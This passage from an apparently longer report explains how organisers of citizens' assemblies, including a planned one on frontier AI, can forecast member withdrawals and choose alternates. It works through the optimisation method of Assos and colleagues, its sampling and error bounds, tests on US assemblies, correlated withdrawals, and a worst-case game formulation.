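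Much of the information that could improve the forecasts is missing. Assos and colleagues had data on 25 panels but fitted the model to only seven, three American and four Canadian, because the organisers of the others had not recorded the same traits. For the Canadian panels, they inferred some people's income from how often those people flew. They had no data on how far members lived from the venue, which practitioners believe affects withdrawal, or on mishaps such as invitations going to spam folders. They therefore see their results as the least that organisers could achieve with better records.

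That is encouraging for an organisation that runs several assemblies a year. A government convening its first assembly on AI has no withdrawal records of its own and would have to use rates from assemblies on other subjects, often in other countries. Its forecast can still be useful as a rough ranking of which groups will shrink most, but the exact percentages will not be very reliable. Later organisers will be able to forecast more accurately if the government records each member's travel time and the date and reason for every withdrawal, using the same categories as earlier assemblies.

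### When withdrawal depends on unrecorded opinions

None of the traits in the US model is an opinion. This does no harm if, among members with the same recorded traits, people leave equally often whatever they think about the subject. In symbols, the condition is

P(leaves | traits, opinion) = P(leaves | traits).

When this holds, organisers can keep the balance of opinion the same on average by replacing each person who leaves with someone of the same age, education and so on, provided the volunteers they draw on hold the same mix of opinions as members with those traits.

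If the condition fails, matching on recorded traits does not make the panel representative again, just as enlarging the panel does not remove the bias caused by uneven volunteering.

Suppose 20 of the invented panel's 40 members are worried about AI. Six of them withdraw, along with two of the other 20. The organisers replace each of the eight with a volunteer of the same age group and education. If 40% of such volunteers are worried, about three of the replacements will be, on average, which brings the total to about 17 of 40. The panel is back to 40 members and meets every quota, but the share who are worried has fallen from 50% to about 43%.

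The uneven withdrawals explain about five of the seven points of this change, and the volunteers' different mix of opinions explains the other two. If four worried members and four others had withdrawn, 48% of the panel would have been worried after the same replacements joined.

Organisers would get no warning from the forecast. The eight people who left could easily include six without a degree and two graduates, almost exactly as predicted. If organisers checked the model's calibration by age and education, they would conclude that it had worked well.

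Organisers might not recognise the problem even if they knew every member's opinion. If eight members left this panel at random, there would be about a 12% chance that six or more of them were worried about AI. One assembly therefore cannot show whether withdrawal depends on opinion. To find out, several assemblies on AI would have to ask their members the same question at the start and publish how many people with each answer left.

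Recording members' opinions helps straight away with replacement, because the organisers can replace members who are worried about AI with volunteers who are also worried. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a long-running British panel whose selection criteria included political views and concern about climate change. When some members left because their lives had changed, the organisers recruited seven new people to fill the specific gaps in those criteria.

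It is harder to decide which opinions matter. The Finnish results suggest recording attitudes to the subject itself. *Citizen Deliberation in Germany*, a study of an assembly on the future of German democracy, concludes that organisers must select on attitudes if they want to represent politically alienated citizens. *Representative personalities* (2024), which reports an Austrian field experiment with 14,999 people, found that participants differed from the population in their *locus of control*, meaning how far people believe that they, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. This could matter on a panel about AI, since someone who thinks ordinary people have no influence over technology may see little point in staying.

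One question about AI on the registration form will not capture all of this, but it would reveal the imbalance in the example without the organisers having to guess which other attitudes were involved.

### What might keep members from leaving

Preventing a withdrawal is better than replacing the member, especially if the person who leaves holds an opinion that nobody has recorded. Organisers commonly offer pay, childcare and travel expenses, and they can also contact members early and shorten the wait before the first session. There is less evidence for all of these measures than their popularity suggests, and most of it concerns whether people agree to take part rather than whether they stay.

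Paying members is the best-supported way to reduce withdrawals. In *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, Kübler and Rochat review a 2010 American experiment in which researchers described imaginary discussion events and varied the details. People were more willing to attend when the event paid $25 than when it paid nothing. Whether it lasted an hour or a day made no difference, nor did holding it online. In a later experiment on meetings about public budgets, people were less willing to attend longer meetings. Both experiments asked about imaginary events, so they do not show who would have turned up, let alone returned for a second weekend.

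The most generous real case is Austria's Good Council, a private assembly that met over six weekends in 2024 to give away €25 million of an activist's inheritance. Members received €1,200 a weekend, while Austria's national climate assembly paid €100. The organisers also provided interpreters and paid for childcare, at the venue or at home, and for a companion for a disabled member. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports that 14.2% of the 10,000 people invited registered, compared with the roughly 5% expected from earlier assemblies. Only two of the 50 members needed replacing, one before the first weekend and one after it.

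A loss of 4% over three months is very low, but pay may not be the reason. Members may have stayed because they were giving away a fortune with the international press watching, and there was no similar unpaid assembly to compare them with. In Haselmayer's survey of 302 members, substitutes and unselected volunteers, financial motives mattered more to unemployed people, people less interested in politics and people who knew less about the subject, which suggests that pay helped attract them. If pay also helps these people stay, it would reduce withdrawals in some of the groups that assemblies most often lose.

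Paying members €1,200 a weekend did not remove the differences in who volunteered. University graduates' share of registrations was 2.3 times their share of the population, and the ratio for people with only compulsory schooling was 0.4. People who considered Austria's distribution of wealth fair were also underrepresented. They made up 13% of those who registered, although the organisers' quota gave them 12 of the 50 seats. Spada and Peixoto add that nobody knows whether much larger payments would introduce new biases.

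Few public bodies could justify that rate anyway. Paying 50 members for six weekends cost about €360,000. The *How to guides* from Involve, a British charity that runs assemblies, suggest about £75 a day plus travel expenses, and provision for interpretation and caring costs. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* recommends pay, expenses and support with childcare and eldercare. This is sensible professional advice, but neither source reports a measured effect on withdrawal.

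Even so, childcare and help with travel have a clear rationale because they remove practical obstacles to attending, such as having to find a babysitter for every session. On the invented panel, halving the withdrawal rate among members without a degree, from 25% to 12.5%, would leave 21 of them instead of 18, and their share would be about 59% instead of 56%. No study shows that childcare or any other support would reduce withdrawals by that much.

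Organisers can also reduce travel by recruiting people who live near the venue. Everyone on the British energy panel lived within 90 minutes of central Manchester. A national assembly on AI cannot do that without excluding much of the country, so it would have to pay for hotels, meet in several places or hold some sessions online.

Some scheduling problems arise before the draw. For *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, Jacquet (2017) interviewed 34 people who had declined invitations to three Belgian mini-publics, none of which offered payment. They often mentioned other commitments on the same dates, and often doubted that the event would affect politics. Organisers can reduce date clashes by putting every date in the invitation, as the Swiss assembly on AI did when it asked people whether they could attend all four days. They can address the doubts only if the commissioning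 body has promised to respond properly to the recommendations.

Early contact mainly lets organisers find problems while there is time to fix them. A phone call soon after the draw would show whether a silent member has changed their mind or never saw the email. A second call before the opening session could uncover a missing train ticket or a problem with childcare. Early contact costs little, so it is worth doing even though no study has isolated its effect.

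A shorter wait before the assembly starts should also reduce withdrawals, because illness, new jobs and family emergencies are less likely to arise in six weeks than in six months. But if the wait is too short, the organisers won't have time to replace people who decline early with others from the pool. A few weeks is probably a reasonable compromise, although nobody has compared assemblies with different waits.

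An assembly can keep most of its members through a long interruption once they are involved. Scotland's national assembly had a long gap between its fourth and fifth weekends and then moved online, yet few members left. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, a research report on the process, describes the organisers' sustained efforts to support accessibility and inclusion, and treats the high retention as a sign that members were satisfied. Those members had already spent four weekends together, so their staying is weak evidence that people who have yet to meet would do the same.

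*The Good Council* (2025), a second study of the Austrian assembly, notes that causal evidence on citizens' assemblies in general is still limited. Organisers could randomly assign some members to receive an extra phone call or a higher travel allowance and compare how many stay, but they would need to combine results from many assemblies to detect an effect. On a panel of 40, the difference between six withdrawals and three could easily be due to chance.

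Practical support can keep a member who wants to attend but is struggling to do so. It will do much less for someone who distrusts the organisers, feels outnumbered or dislikes arguments, and withdrawals for these reasons are the most likely to distort the balance of opinion. How the organisers run the sessions may matter more for these members. Kübler and Rochat surveyed 2,710 people in three Swiss municipalities about their local assemblies, which are open to all citizens. Respondents were most willing to attend meetings that combined disagreement with a search for consensus, and less willing to attend very adversarial or very harmonious ones. An emphasis on community also made people more willing to attend, particularly those otherwise disengaged from politics. These answers are also about joining rather than staying, but they suggest that a sceptical member needs room to disagree as well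 as a friendly welcome.

### Whether AI as a subject puts particular people off

The EPFL AI Center suspected that unfamiliarity with AI kept some people from answering the Swiss questionnaire. If so, it may also deter people from volunteering, and people unfamiliar with AI who do volunteer may leave once the evidence becomes technical.

The experiments that Kübler and Rochat review provide little evidence that subject matter generally affects people's willingness to take part. The 2010 study found people equally willing to discuss immigration and an unspecified topic, and the study of public budgets found no difference between policy fields. But people usually feel entitled to an opinion about immigration or local spending without technical knowledge, and they may not feel the same about testing frontier AI systems.

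Some indirect signs suggest that confidence matters. Jacquet found that some people refused because they believed they were not capable of taking part in politics. In Austria, pay mattered more to people who knew less about the subject, which suggests that interest alone would not have brought them in. Education quotas only partly correct for this, because some graduates feel lost in conversations about computers and some people who left school early do not.

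The effect of losing members who lack confidence depends on whether their opinions differ from those of other members. If they are more wary of AI than others with the same education, a technical presentation on the first morning that leads them to withdraw could change the balance of opinion even if the panel still meets every quota. If their opinions are much the same, the panel loses their experience of everyday life, but its votes may hardly change. No assembly on AI has published results that settle which is the case.

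Organisers could use the invitations to test whether a technical description of the subject deters people from volunteering. Half of the letters, chosen at random, would describe AI's effects on work, schools and public safety, and the other half would describe frontier models and the rules for developing them. If they sent 12,000 letters and the first version drew 120 volunteers and the second 80, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. Comparing the two groups' registration forms would then show which kinds of people the technical version had deterred. Withdrawals would be too few to compare in the same way, so organisers would have to ask each departing member whether the subject had contributed to their decision.

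## Choosing alternates before the first session

Organisers cannot recruit on the opening day, so they have to choose alternates weeks earlier, while every member still intends to come. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 could recruit later because its meetings were spread over many months. According to its *Selection of members*, the assembly replaced 53 members in all and recruited 11 of the replacements between its first and second meetings. An assembly that meets on two successive weekends has no time to recruit between them.

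Organisers who choose alternates before the first session can forecast how many members will withdraw, but not which ones. For the invented panel of 40, the forecast is 7.6 withdrawals, about six of them by members without a degree. A good set of alternates therefore has to work tolerably well for most of the groups of members who might leave.

### Duplicate panels and extra seats

*Organising a Democratic Lottery*, a guide from the European non-profit FIDE, recommends drawing alternates by the same criteria as members, recruiting at least 10% more people than the assembly needs, and calling on alternates only before the process starts. A panel of 40 would need at least four alternates. If the forecast for the hypothetical panel is right, four would be enough only about one time in eleven.

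A full duplicate panel avoids that shortage but costs more. FIDE puts the usual payment at €50 to €100 a day, so before travel and hotels, 40 alternates would cost €2,000 to €4,000 for the opening day, compared with €400 to €800 for eight. Most of the 40 would go home without a seat.

A duplicate panel doesn't account for some groups withdrawing more than others, and it may not closely match the original. The invented panel has 12 people under 45 without a degree, and only eight more remain in the pool. A second panel could still meet every quota by including more young graduates, but it would then have too few replacements for young members without a degree, who are the most likely to withdraw.

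Adding extra seats to the panel is simpler, and nobody has to wait on standby. But each extra person is a full member whether or not anyone leaves. If the invented panel of 40 starts with eight extra people and only three members withdraw, it will have 45 members and probably too many from some groups. With alternates, organisers can see who is missing before deciding whom to seat, which is why *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* describes alternates as more powerful than a panel designed to withstand losses.

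Assos and colleagues also adapted their method to choose extra members, with a cap on the surplus from any group. But they found no practical way to calculate the best enlarged quotas, because many panels can satisfy the same quotas and some withstand withdrawals much better than others.

### Scoring a set of alternates

The method of Assos and colleagues needs five inputs:

- the quotas
- the panel *K*, whose *k* members meet those quotas
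- the pool *N* of *n* volunteers who were not drawn
- the number *a* of alternates that the organisers can afford
- a withdrawal probability *ρ*ᵢ for each member, from a forecast like the one in the previous section

The organisers choose a set *A* of *a* alternates from the pool. After some set *D* of members withdraws, the organisers pick the best replacements *R* from *A*, seating no more people than have left.

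To compare sets of alternates, they need a number for how far the final panel is from its quotas. The researchers call this the loss and study two versions. The met-or-not measure is 0 if the panel satisfies every quota and 1 if it breaks any. The distance measure adds up the size of each breach. If the panel has *c* members from a category whose quota runs from *l* to *u*, that category contributes

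max(0, *l* − *c*, *c* − *u*) / *u*.

The result is zero when a group's size is within the limits. Otherwise, it is the number of people missing or surplus divided by the upper limit, so one missing person counts for more in a small group than in a large one.

The Wisconsin panel described earlier finished two Republicans and three people without degrees short of its lower limits. Dividing each shortfall by that group's upper limit gives a distance loss of 2/44 + 3/70, or about 0.09. The panel's met-or-not loss is 1, and would still be 1 if it had lost every Republican.

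Neither measure counts an empty seat as a fault in itself, so under the distance measure, leaving a seat empty can score better than filling it with someone from a group that is already full. Organisers who care about panel size can treat it as one more quota, as *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* does.

The score for a set of alternates is its average loss over everything that might happen:

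L(*A*) = Σ P(*D*) × (lowest loss achievable with replacements from *A* when *D* withdraws).

The sum covers every possible set *D*, from nobody leaving to everybody leaving. The method assumes that members leave independently, so P(*D*) is the product of *ρ*ᵢ for each member in *D* and 1 − *ρ*ⱼ for each member who stays. The best set of alternates is the one with the lowest score.

Two sets of alternates can have the same average loss even if one of them occasionally leaves the panel badly skewed. Assos and colleagues suggest combining the average with a measure of the worst outcomes, but they have not built a version that does this.

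### Eight alternates for the invented panel

Suppose the organisers of the invented panel can afford eight alternates. The panel has 24 members without a degree and 16 with one, so a proportional split would be five alternates without a degree and three with. But the forecast is 6.0 withdrawals among members without a degree and 1.6 among those with one, which suggests choosing six alternates without a degree and two with.

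The table compares these splits on the education quotas alone. It assumes that the forecast is right, that every alternate turns up, and that the organisers leave a seat empty if nobody with the right level of education is available.

| Alternates without / with a degree | Average empty seats, no degree | Average empty seats, degree | Average distance loss | Chance of meeting both quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
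| None | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.350 | under 0.1% |
| 5 / 3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 39% |
| 6 / 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.053 | 48% |
| 7 / 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.067 | 39% |

The split based on the forecast is best on both measures, but it only reduces the average number of empty seats from about 1.5 to 1.1. Having eight alternates matters much more than how they are split, since any of these splits removes at least four fifths of the loss. Even with the best split, the panel misses a quota more than half the time.

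The panel also has quotas for age, and here the choice of individuals begins to matter. After the draw, the pool still contains 200 volunteers:

- 8 people under 45 without a degree
- 48 older people without a degree
- 52 people under 45 with a degree
- 92 older people with a degree

If the organisers pick six people without degrees at random, only about one of the six will be under 45. Suppose the eight alternates are one young person and five older people without degrees, plus one young graduate and one older graduate. Eight members then withdraw, roughly as forecast: four young people and two older people without degrees, one young graduate and one older graduate. The alternates restore the education balance exactly, but the panel now has 17 people under 45 and 23 who are older, instead of 20 of each.

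To repair both balances, the organisers need five young alternates and three older ones, as well as six without degrees and two with. Several sets fit that description, including these two:

| Alternates | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45, no degree | 4 | 3 |
| 45 or over, no degree | 2 | 3 |
| Under 45, degree | 1 | 2 |
| 45 or over, degree | 1 | 0 |

Either set would repair the panel after the eight withdrawals just described. But if the two graduates stay and only the other six leave, Set A still contains exactly the right replacements, while Set B does not. Set B has six people without degrees, but only three of them are under 45, so seating all six would leave the panel with 19 members under 45 and 21 who are older. Both sets have the same totals for age and education, so quotas on those totals cannot distinguish them.

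The organisers don't always need a close match for each person, however. If a young member without a degree and an older graduate withdraw, a young graduate and an older person without a degree would together restore every quota. Assos and colleagues use a similar case to show why replacing people one at a time can go wrong. Each replacement shares one trait with each departing member, so an organiser who looks for the closest match to each member in turn could just as easily choose two young graduates. The panel would then have too many young people and too many graduates.

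Alternates can withdraw as well. If those in set A withdraw at the same rates as members with the same traits, only about 6.2 of the eight will be available on average. The method can allow for this by simulating withdrawals among the volunteers as well as the panel members, and letting only people who remain available fill a seat. When Assos and colleagues repeated their simulations with unreliable alternates, their method still did better than the usual rules of thumb.

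The analysis used the same withdrawal probabilities for alternates as for members, which may be optimistic. Someone who has no guaranteed seat has less reason to turn down a work shift or book a babysitter. The software accepts separate probabilities for alternates, but organisers can estimate these only if they record which alternates turn up.

### Searching with a sample of possible withdrawals

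With four types of volunteer and two traits, an organiser could compare sets of alternates in a spreadsheet. Real assemblies have many more combinations of traits, and the calculation is impossible to do directly for three reasons.

A pool of 200 people contains about 55 trillion possible sets of eight alternates, too many to score one by one. To score even one set, the organisers would have to consider every group of members who might withdraw. Each member either stays or leaves, so a panel of *k* people has 2^*k* possible outcomes, or about 1.1 trillion for a panel of 40. For each outcome, the organisers would also have to find the best replacements among the alternates.

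Assos and colleagues sample the 2^*k* outcomes instead of evaluating all of them. Their software simulates an outcome by tossing a weighted coin for each member, so a member with a 30% withdrawal probability leaves in about 30% of the simulations. It runs a few hundred simulations and uses their average loss to estimate the average over all outcomes.

The two remaining problems can be written as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. One set of yes-or-no variables represents which volunteers become alternates, and another represents which of them fill a seat in each simulated outcome. There must be exactly *a* alternates, only alternates can fill seats, and replacements cannot outnumber withdrawals. Standard software looks for the values with the lowest average loss. With 200 volunteers and 300 simulated outcomes, this involves about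 60,000 yes-or-no choices about who fills a seat. The alternates must be the same in every simulated outcome, but the replacements chosen from them can vary, as they can in reality.

No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. The researchers accept the risk of a slow solution because the software works well on problems of the size that assemblies produce, as long as the number of simulated outcomes is small.

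A small sample of simulated withdrawals can provably be enough. The risk is that a poor set of alternates can look good because the sampled withdrawals happen to suit it. For any single set, each additional batch of samples reduces the chance of a seriously misleading result by a constant factor. If one batch halves the chance, two batches quarter it.

The search compares an enormous number of sets, and the sample must be reliable for every one of them. But the number of batches needed depends on how many times the number of sets must be halved to reach one, which is about 46 for 55 trillion sets. A pool of 2,000 instead of 200 would give over a hundred million times as many sets but require only about 72 halvings.

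In general, *a* alternates from a pool of *n* people make at most *n*^*a* sets, and the logarithm of *n*^*a* is *a* log *n*. The number of samples therefore needs to grow only in proportion to *a* log *n*. For the met-or-not measure, the full result is that a sample of size

*s* = O((*a* log *n* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²)

is enough to find alternates whose average loss is within *ε* of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The formula for the distance measure has one more small term. The size of the panel does not appear in either, although it was what made the number of outcomes so large. Precision costs more, since halving *ε* requires four times as many samples.

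When an assembly is balanced on only a few traits, many volunteers are interchangeable, so the number of samples need not grow with the pool. The invented pool has four types of people, so a set of eight alternates can have only 165 different mixes of types.

The theorem gives the rate of growth but not the exact number of samples, so the researchers tried different sample sizes on data from one US assembly and settled on 300.

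### How forecasting errors affect the two measures

The sampling theorem assumes the withdrawal probabilities are correct. In practice they are estimates, and errors in them affect the two measures very differently. Let *γ* be the largest error in any member's probability, so *γ* = 0.05 means every estimate is within five percentage points of the true probability.

Assos and colleagues prove that, however small *γ* is, the error can turn almost certain success under the met-or-not measure into almost certain failure. In their example, a single trait divides the panel into two equal groups. Members of one group withdraw with probability *γ*, and members of the other never withdraw. The forecast swaps these probabilities, so the organisers, who can choose enough alternates to replace one whole group, choose them all from the group that never withdraws.

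The quotas fail if even one member leaves, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *γ*)^(*k*/2). With an error of one percentage point, this probability is 18% for a panel of 40, 40% for a panel of 100 and 95% for a panel of 600. An error this small therefore makes failure almost certain only in panels much larger than most assemblies. But a forecast based on a few past assemblies could easily be off by ten points, which would raise the probability for a panel of 40 to 88%.

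The average distance loss in the same example is simply *γ*, whatever the size of the panel. A larger panel loses more people, but each of them counts for less. For the general case, the researchers prove that forecasting errors add at most

2*γm* + *ε*

to the average distance loss, with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the sample is large enough. Here *m* is the number of categories with quotas, such as "under 45" or "no degree", and *ε* again allows for sampling error.

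The proof corrects the estimated probabilities one member at a time. Changing one member's probability by at most *γ* changes whether that person leaves in at most a fraction *γ* of outcomes. In those outcomes, the panel gains or loses one person in each of that member's categories, which changes the loss by at most 1/*u* per category. A category has at most *u* members on the original panel, so the changes add up to at most *γ* per category, or *γm* altogether. The factor of two appears because the proof switches between the true and estimated probabilities twice.

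The proof relaxes one rule by allowing organisers to seat more replacements than there were withdrawals. The researchers could not establish whether the bound holds when that rule is enforced.

Even if it does, it guarantees little for a real assembly. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* points out that real assemblies have roughly 20 to 30 categories. With 25 categories and errors of up to ten points, the bound allows an extra loss of 5, while Assos and colleagues put the maximum possible loss for one of their US assemblies at 2.9. They also show that the bound cannot be much lower in the worst case. The bound is mainly useful as reassurance that the extra loss shrinks in proportion to the forecast errors.

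The damage is usually far smaller than the bound. Suppose the forecast for the invented panel has the right total but the wrong pattern, and every member actually has the same 19% chance of leaving. The largest error is then 11 percentage points. On the education quotas alone, the average distance losses are:

| Alternates without / with a degree | If the forecast is right | If every member has a 19% chance |
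|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 | 0.091 | 0.060 |
| 5 / 3 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| 6 / 2 | 0.053 | 0.088 |

With a correct forecast, the organisers would have chosen four and four in the second case. Choosing six and two instead adds about 0.03 to the loss, compared with a bound of 0.44 for two categories. Still, compared with the proportional split, relying on the forecast lowers the loss by only 0.011 if the forecast is right and raises it by 0.025 if it is wrong in this way. An organiser with weak records might reasonably prefer five and three.

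### Tests on three US assemblies

Assos and colleagues tested their method on the three US assemblies from which they had estimated withdrawal rates. They had the quotas, the traits of everyone in the pool and the alternates the organisers had used. They ran the met-or-not and distance versions, each with 300 simulated outcomes, and a second distance version that gave every member the same average probability of withdrawing.

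They compared these with two rules of thumb. One makes the alternates a smaller version of the panel by scaling the quotas down to the number of alternates. If 40% of the panel must be graduates, so must about 40% of the alternates. The other ranks members from most to least likely to withdraw and, in that order, picks the unused volunteer who shares the most traits with each member.

In the first test, the researchers checked how well each set of alternates would have handled the withdrawals that actually happened. As before, each assembly's forecast was based on the other two. The two rules of thumb had the highest losses for most numbers of alternates, but no method was always best. The distance version with forecasts seemed to do best in the second assembly, but in the other two it did worse than the version that assumed equal probabilities.

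That pattern fits the forecasts' uneven calibration, but it is weak evidence because each assembly gives only one set of withdrawals. The third assembly had only one withdrawal, so any method would have done reasonably well there.

The second test replaced the actual withdrawals with 300 simulated ones per assembly and assumed the estimated probabilities were correct. The distance version had the lowest loss in all three assemblies. With half as many alternates as panel members, it did as well as choosing replacements from the entire pool after seeing who had left. Those alternates made up 7%, 8% and 16% of the three pools.

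The distance version was bound to do well, because the researchers scored it on the quantity it minimises and gave it the correct probabilities. The simulation does show how large its advantage is and how many alternates are needed. The method also did well on five other measures, such as the largest single breach of a quota and the number of groups left with nobody on the panel. In four Canadian assemblies, where the quotas covered fewer categories, the researchers found similar but weaker trends, with more exceptions.

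For a panel of 40, having half as many alternates as panel members means recruiting 20. At the rates FIDE reports, they would cost €1,000 to €2,000 for the opening day, half the price of a duplicate panel. Organisers who can't afford that can run the software with fewer alternates and stop at the number where adding another would barely reduce the loss.

The result for the version that assumed equal probabilities is the most useful one for a government convening its first assembly on AI, because that version needs no records of past withdrawals. In the simulations it clearly beat both rules of thumb, including the one that used the forecasts, because it chose people whose combinations of traits work well together. Its advantage is likely to be smaller when there are few traits. For the invented panel, judged on education alone, it would choose four alternates from each group and do worse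 than the proportional split if the forecast is right.

The third test gave each panel six alternates and added random errors to the correct probabilities. The version with forecasts did better than the equal-probability version until the errors could reach 40 percentage points in the first assembly and more than 60 in the second. In the third assembly, the two versions did equally well at first, but the version with forecasts became slightly worse as the errors grew.

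This seems to conflict with the first test, in which ordinary forecasts did worse than equal probabilities in two of three assemblies. Bad luck may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the simulated errors were independent for each member, so many cancelled out within a group. A real forecast is more likely to be wrong about a whole group at once, for example by underestimating withdrawals among all renters, and such errors don't cancel out.

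### Keeping an element of chance

Unlike the lottery that de Azevedo and Gölz designed for the original panel, the method for choosing alternates selects the best set and is not designed to be random. If only one set is best, its members are certain to be chosen and everyone else has no chance.

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* reports experiments on six Australian assemblies, using the method of Assos and colleagues to select a whole panel rather than alternates. In all six, at least one volunteer was certain of a place and at least one had no chance.

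The problem is less serious for alternates, because everyone in their pool has already had a chance in the main draw and alternates get a seat only if somebody leaves. But Assos and colleagues warn that their method could favour groups whose members rarely withdraw, and that a predictable route onto the panel would make the process easier to manipulate. On a contested subject such as AI, organisers would also find it harder to defend an alternate picked by software than one picked by lot.

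When several volunteers have the same recorded traits, the organisers can reintroduce random selection without affecting the quotas. The software calculates how many alternates of each type they need, and the organisers draw lots to choose the individuals. For set A, they would draw four of the eight remaining young people without degrees, two of the 48 older people without degrees, one of the 52 young graduates and one of the 92 older graduates.

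The chances of becoming an alternate would still be very unequal, at 50% for young volunteers without degrees and about 1% for older graduates. Counting the original draw, 16 of the 20 young volunteers without degrees would become members or alternates, compared with nine of the 100 older graduates. Most of this gap comes from the skewed pool, as it did in the original draw.

A lottery within each type achieves little when an assembly records five or six traits, because many volunteers then have a unique combination. Assos and colleagues suggest finding as many equally good sets of alternates as possible and drawing one at random, with the odds adjusted to make individual chances as equal as possible. If there are too few such sets, the organisers can include slightly worse ones, which raises the average loss somewhat. Nobody has yet worked out how best to balance average loss against equal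 chances for alternates, so organisers who try this should decide how much extra loss they will accept before they see which volunteers it would admit.

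## Guarding against wrong forecasts and linked withdrawals

Organisers who choose alternates by the method of Assos and colleagues need a withdrawal probability for each member, and they assume that members leave independently. If the probabilities are wrong, the organisers will probably get a somewhat worse mix of alternates. If members leave together, the organisers may have far too few alternates, whatever the mix.

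### How links between members widen the range of losses

Suppose each of 40 members has a 20% chance of withdrawing. The expected number of withdrawals is eight, whether or not the withdrawals are connected, but the connection affects how far the actual number is likely to be from eight. If *n* members each withdraw with probability *p*, and every pair of withdrawals has correlation *r*, the variance of the total is

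*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far the total typically differs from its average. When members leave independently, *r* is zero, the variance is 6.4 and the standard deviation is about 2.5. When *r* is 0.1, the variance is 6.4 × 4.9, or about 31.4, and the standard deviation is 5.6.

A correlation of 0.1 between withdrawals has little effect on any two members. If one leaves, the chance that the other leaves too rises from 20% to 28%. But a panel of 40 contains 780 pairs, and together their correlations account for about four fifths of the variance in the number of members who leave.

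Enlarging the panel does little to help when withdrawals are linked. With a correlation of 0.1 between members' withdrawals, increasing the panel from 40 to 400 members reduces the standard deviation of the share who withdraw only from 14 to 13 percentage points. With independent withdrawals, the same increase reduces it from 6.3 to 2 percentage points.

A shared cause can easily produce a link of this size. Suppose one assembly in ten suffers a serious disruption, and each member has a 56% chance of leaving a disrupted assembly and a 16% chance of leaving any other. The average chance of leaving is still 20%, and the correlation between any two members is 0.09. If withdrawals were independent, organisers with 12 reliable alternates would run out about 4% of the time, and would usually be one or two people short. With the shared cause, they would run out about 11% of the time, and in a disrupted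 assembly they would be ten people short on average.

Past records may not show this risk. If one assembly in ten suffers such a disruption, there is a 73% chance that three past assemblies include none. The organisers would then forecast a withdrawal rate of about 16% and have no reason to suspect that withdrawals are linked.

### What could make members leave together

Assos and colleagues justify treating withdrawals as independent on the grounds that organisers draw members at random from a large population. Members are unlikely to know each other, so one person's departure should not affect another's. This is reasonable before the first session, but strangers can still leave for the same reason.

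The pandemic gave members of Ireland's assembly on gender equality such a reason. They held an opening event and one working weekend in early 2020, then waited until October and resumed online (Citizens' Assembly, 2023). At least six left because of the move online. Another five left without answering the organisers' messages, so nobody knows why.

The assembly had a list of 99 substitutes, one for every member, but too few of them had some of the combinations of traits the assembly needed. Health restrictions also prevented the organisers from recruiting more people door to door, as they had for the list. Of the 42 replacements over the assembly's lifetime, the organisers recruited 23 by telephone from a research company's panel of nearly 5,000 adults.

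The pandemic may not have raised the total number of withdrawals, since the previous Irish assembly had replaced 53 members without a pandemic. Still, a single event such as a pandemic can drive members away and cut off the supply of replacements at the same time. Organisers who assume that such an event won't affect alternates will overestimate how many they have.

An assembly on frontier AI could face several shared causes:

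- A major incident involving an AI system could call members in the affected industries back to work, or make the responsibility of serving seem too great. It could also make some members more determined to stay.
- A press campaign that portrays the panel as biased could persuade members that nobody will respect their recommendations.
- A leaked membership list could expose members to abuse, or to questions from their employers.

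The Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly member replaced after link to pro-choice group emerges* reports that an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens apparently replaced one member shortly after its first meeting, when his past membership of a campaign group came to light. A leaked list of members would let journalists and campaigners search everyone's past at once. Members might also agree to leave together to influence the result, and an organiser cannot treat those withdrawals as chance.

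Organisers can build a shared cause of withdrawals into the method for choosing alternates. Only the simulation of withdrawals assumes that members leave independently, and the theorem on sample size holds for any pattern of withdrawals that the software can simulate. The software could therefore first toss a coin to decide whether a disruption occurs, then give each member a 56% chance of leaving if it does and a 16% chance if it doesn't. Assos and colleagues did not test this, and organisers would have to guess how likely a disruption is and whom it would drive away.

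### A game against an imagined opponent

In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026) avoid that guess by looking for the panel that does best when withdrawals follow the most damaging pattern within certain limits. Assos and colleagues, including Flanigan, had proposed studying a worst-case version of the problem and expected it to need different algorithms.

The method selects the original panel, without alternates, so that the people who remain after withdrawals come as close as possible to the quotas. Gambhir and colleagues describe the problem as a game between an organiser and an imagined opponent who wants to unbalance the panel.

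The organiser's move is to give each volunteer in the pool a selection probability. To keep the lottery reasonably equal, each probability must lie between a lower limit *α* and an upper limit *β*. With limits of 10% and 60%, for example, every volunteer would have some chance of a seat and none would be certain of one.

The opponent sees these probabilities and decides how likely each possible set of withdrawals is, subject to two rules:

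- Each person's withdrawal probability must stay within an error radius *γ* of the forecast. If the forecast is 20% and *γ* is 0.15, the opponent can choose anything from 5% to 35%.
- The expected number of withdrawals across the whole pool must equal the number in the forecast.

The rules do not restrict how people's withdrawals are linked. The opponent could make all the young volunteers leave in the same few scenarios and stay in all the others. Even when *γ* is zero and every individual probability matches the forecast, the opponent can still choose who leaves together.

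To score the result, Gambhir and colleagues treat a selection probability as a fraction of a member. Twenty volunteers with a 60% chance each count as 12 members. If the set *D* withdraws, the size of group *g* is

*S* = sum of *p*ᵢ over everyone in *g* who is not in *D*,

where *p*ᵢ is volunteer *i*'s selection probability. If the group's quota runs from *l* to *u*, its breach is (*l* − *S*)/*u* when the group is too small and (*S* − *u*)/*u* when it is too large. The loss is the largest breach of any quota, averaged over the opponent's scenarios. The distance measure of Assos and colleagues adds up all the breaches, whereas this one counts only the worst. The total size of the panel is one of the quotas.

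The organiser wants the selection probabilities with the lowest loss against the opponent's best reply:

minimum over *p* of [maximum over the opponent's patterns of the average loss].

### From fractions to whole people

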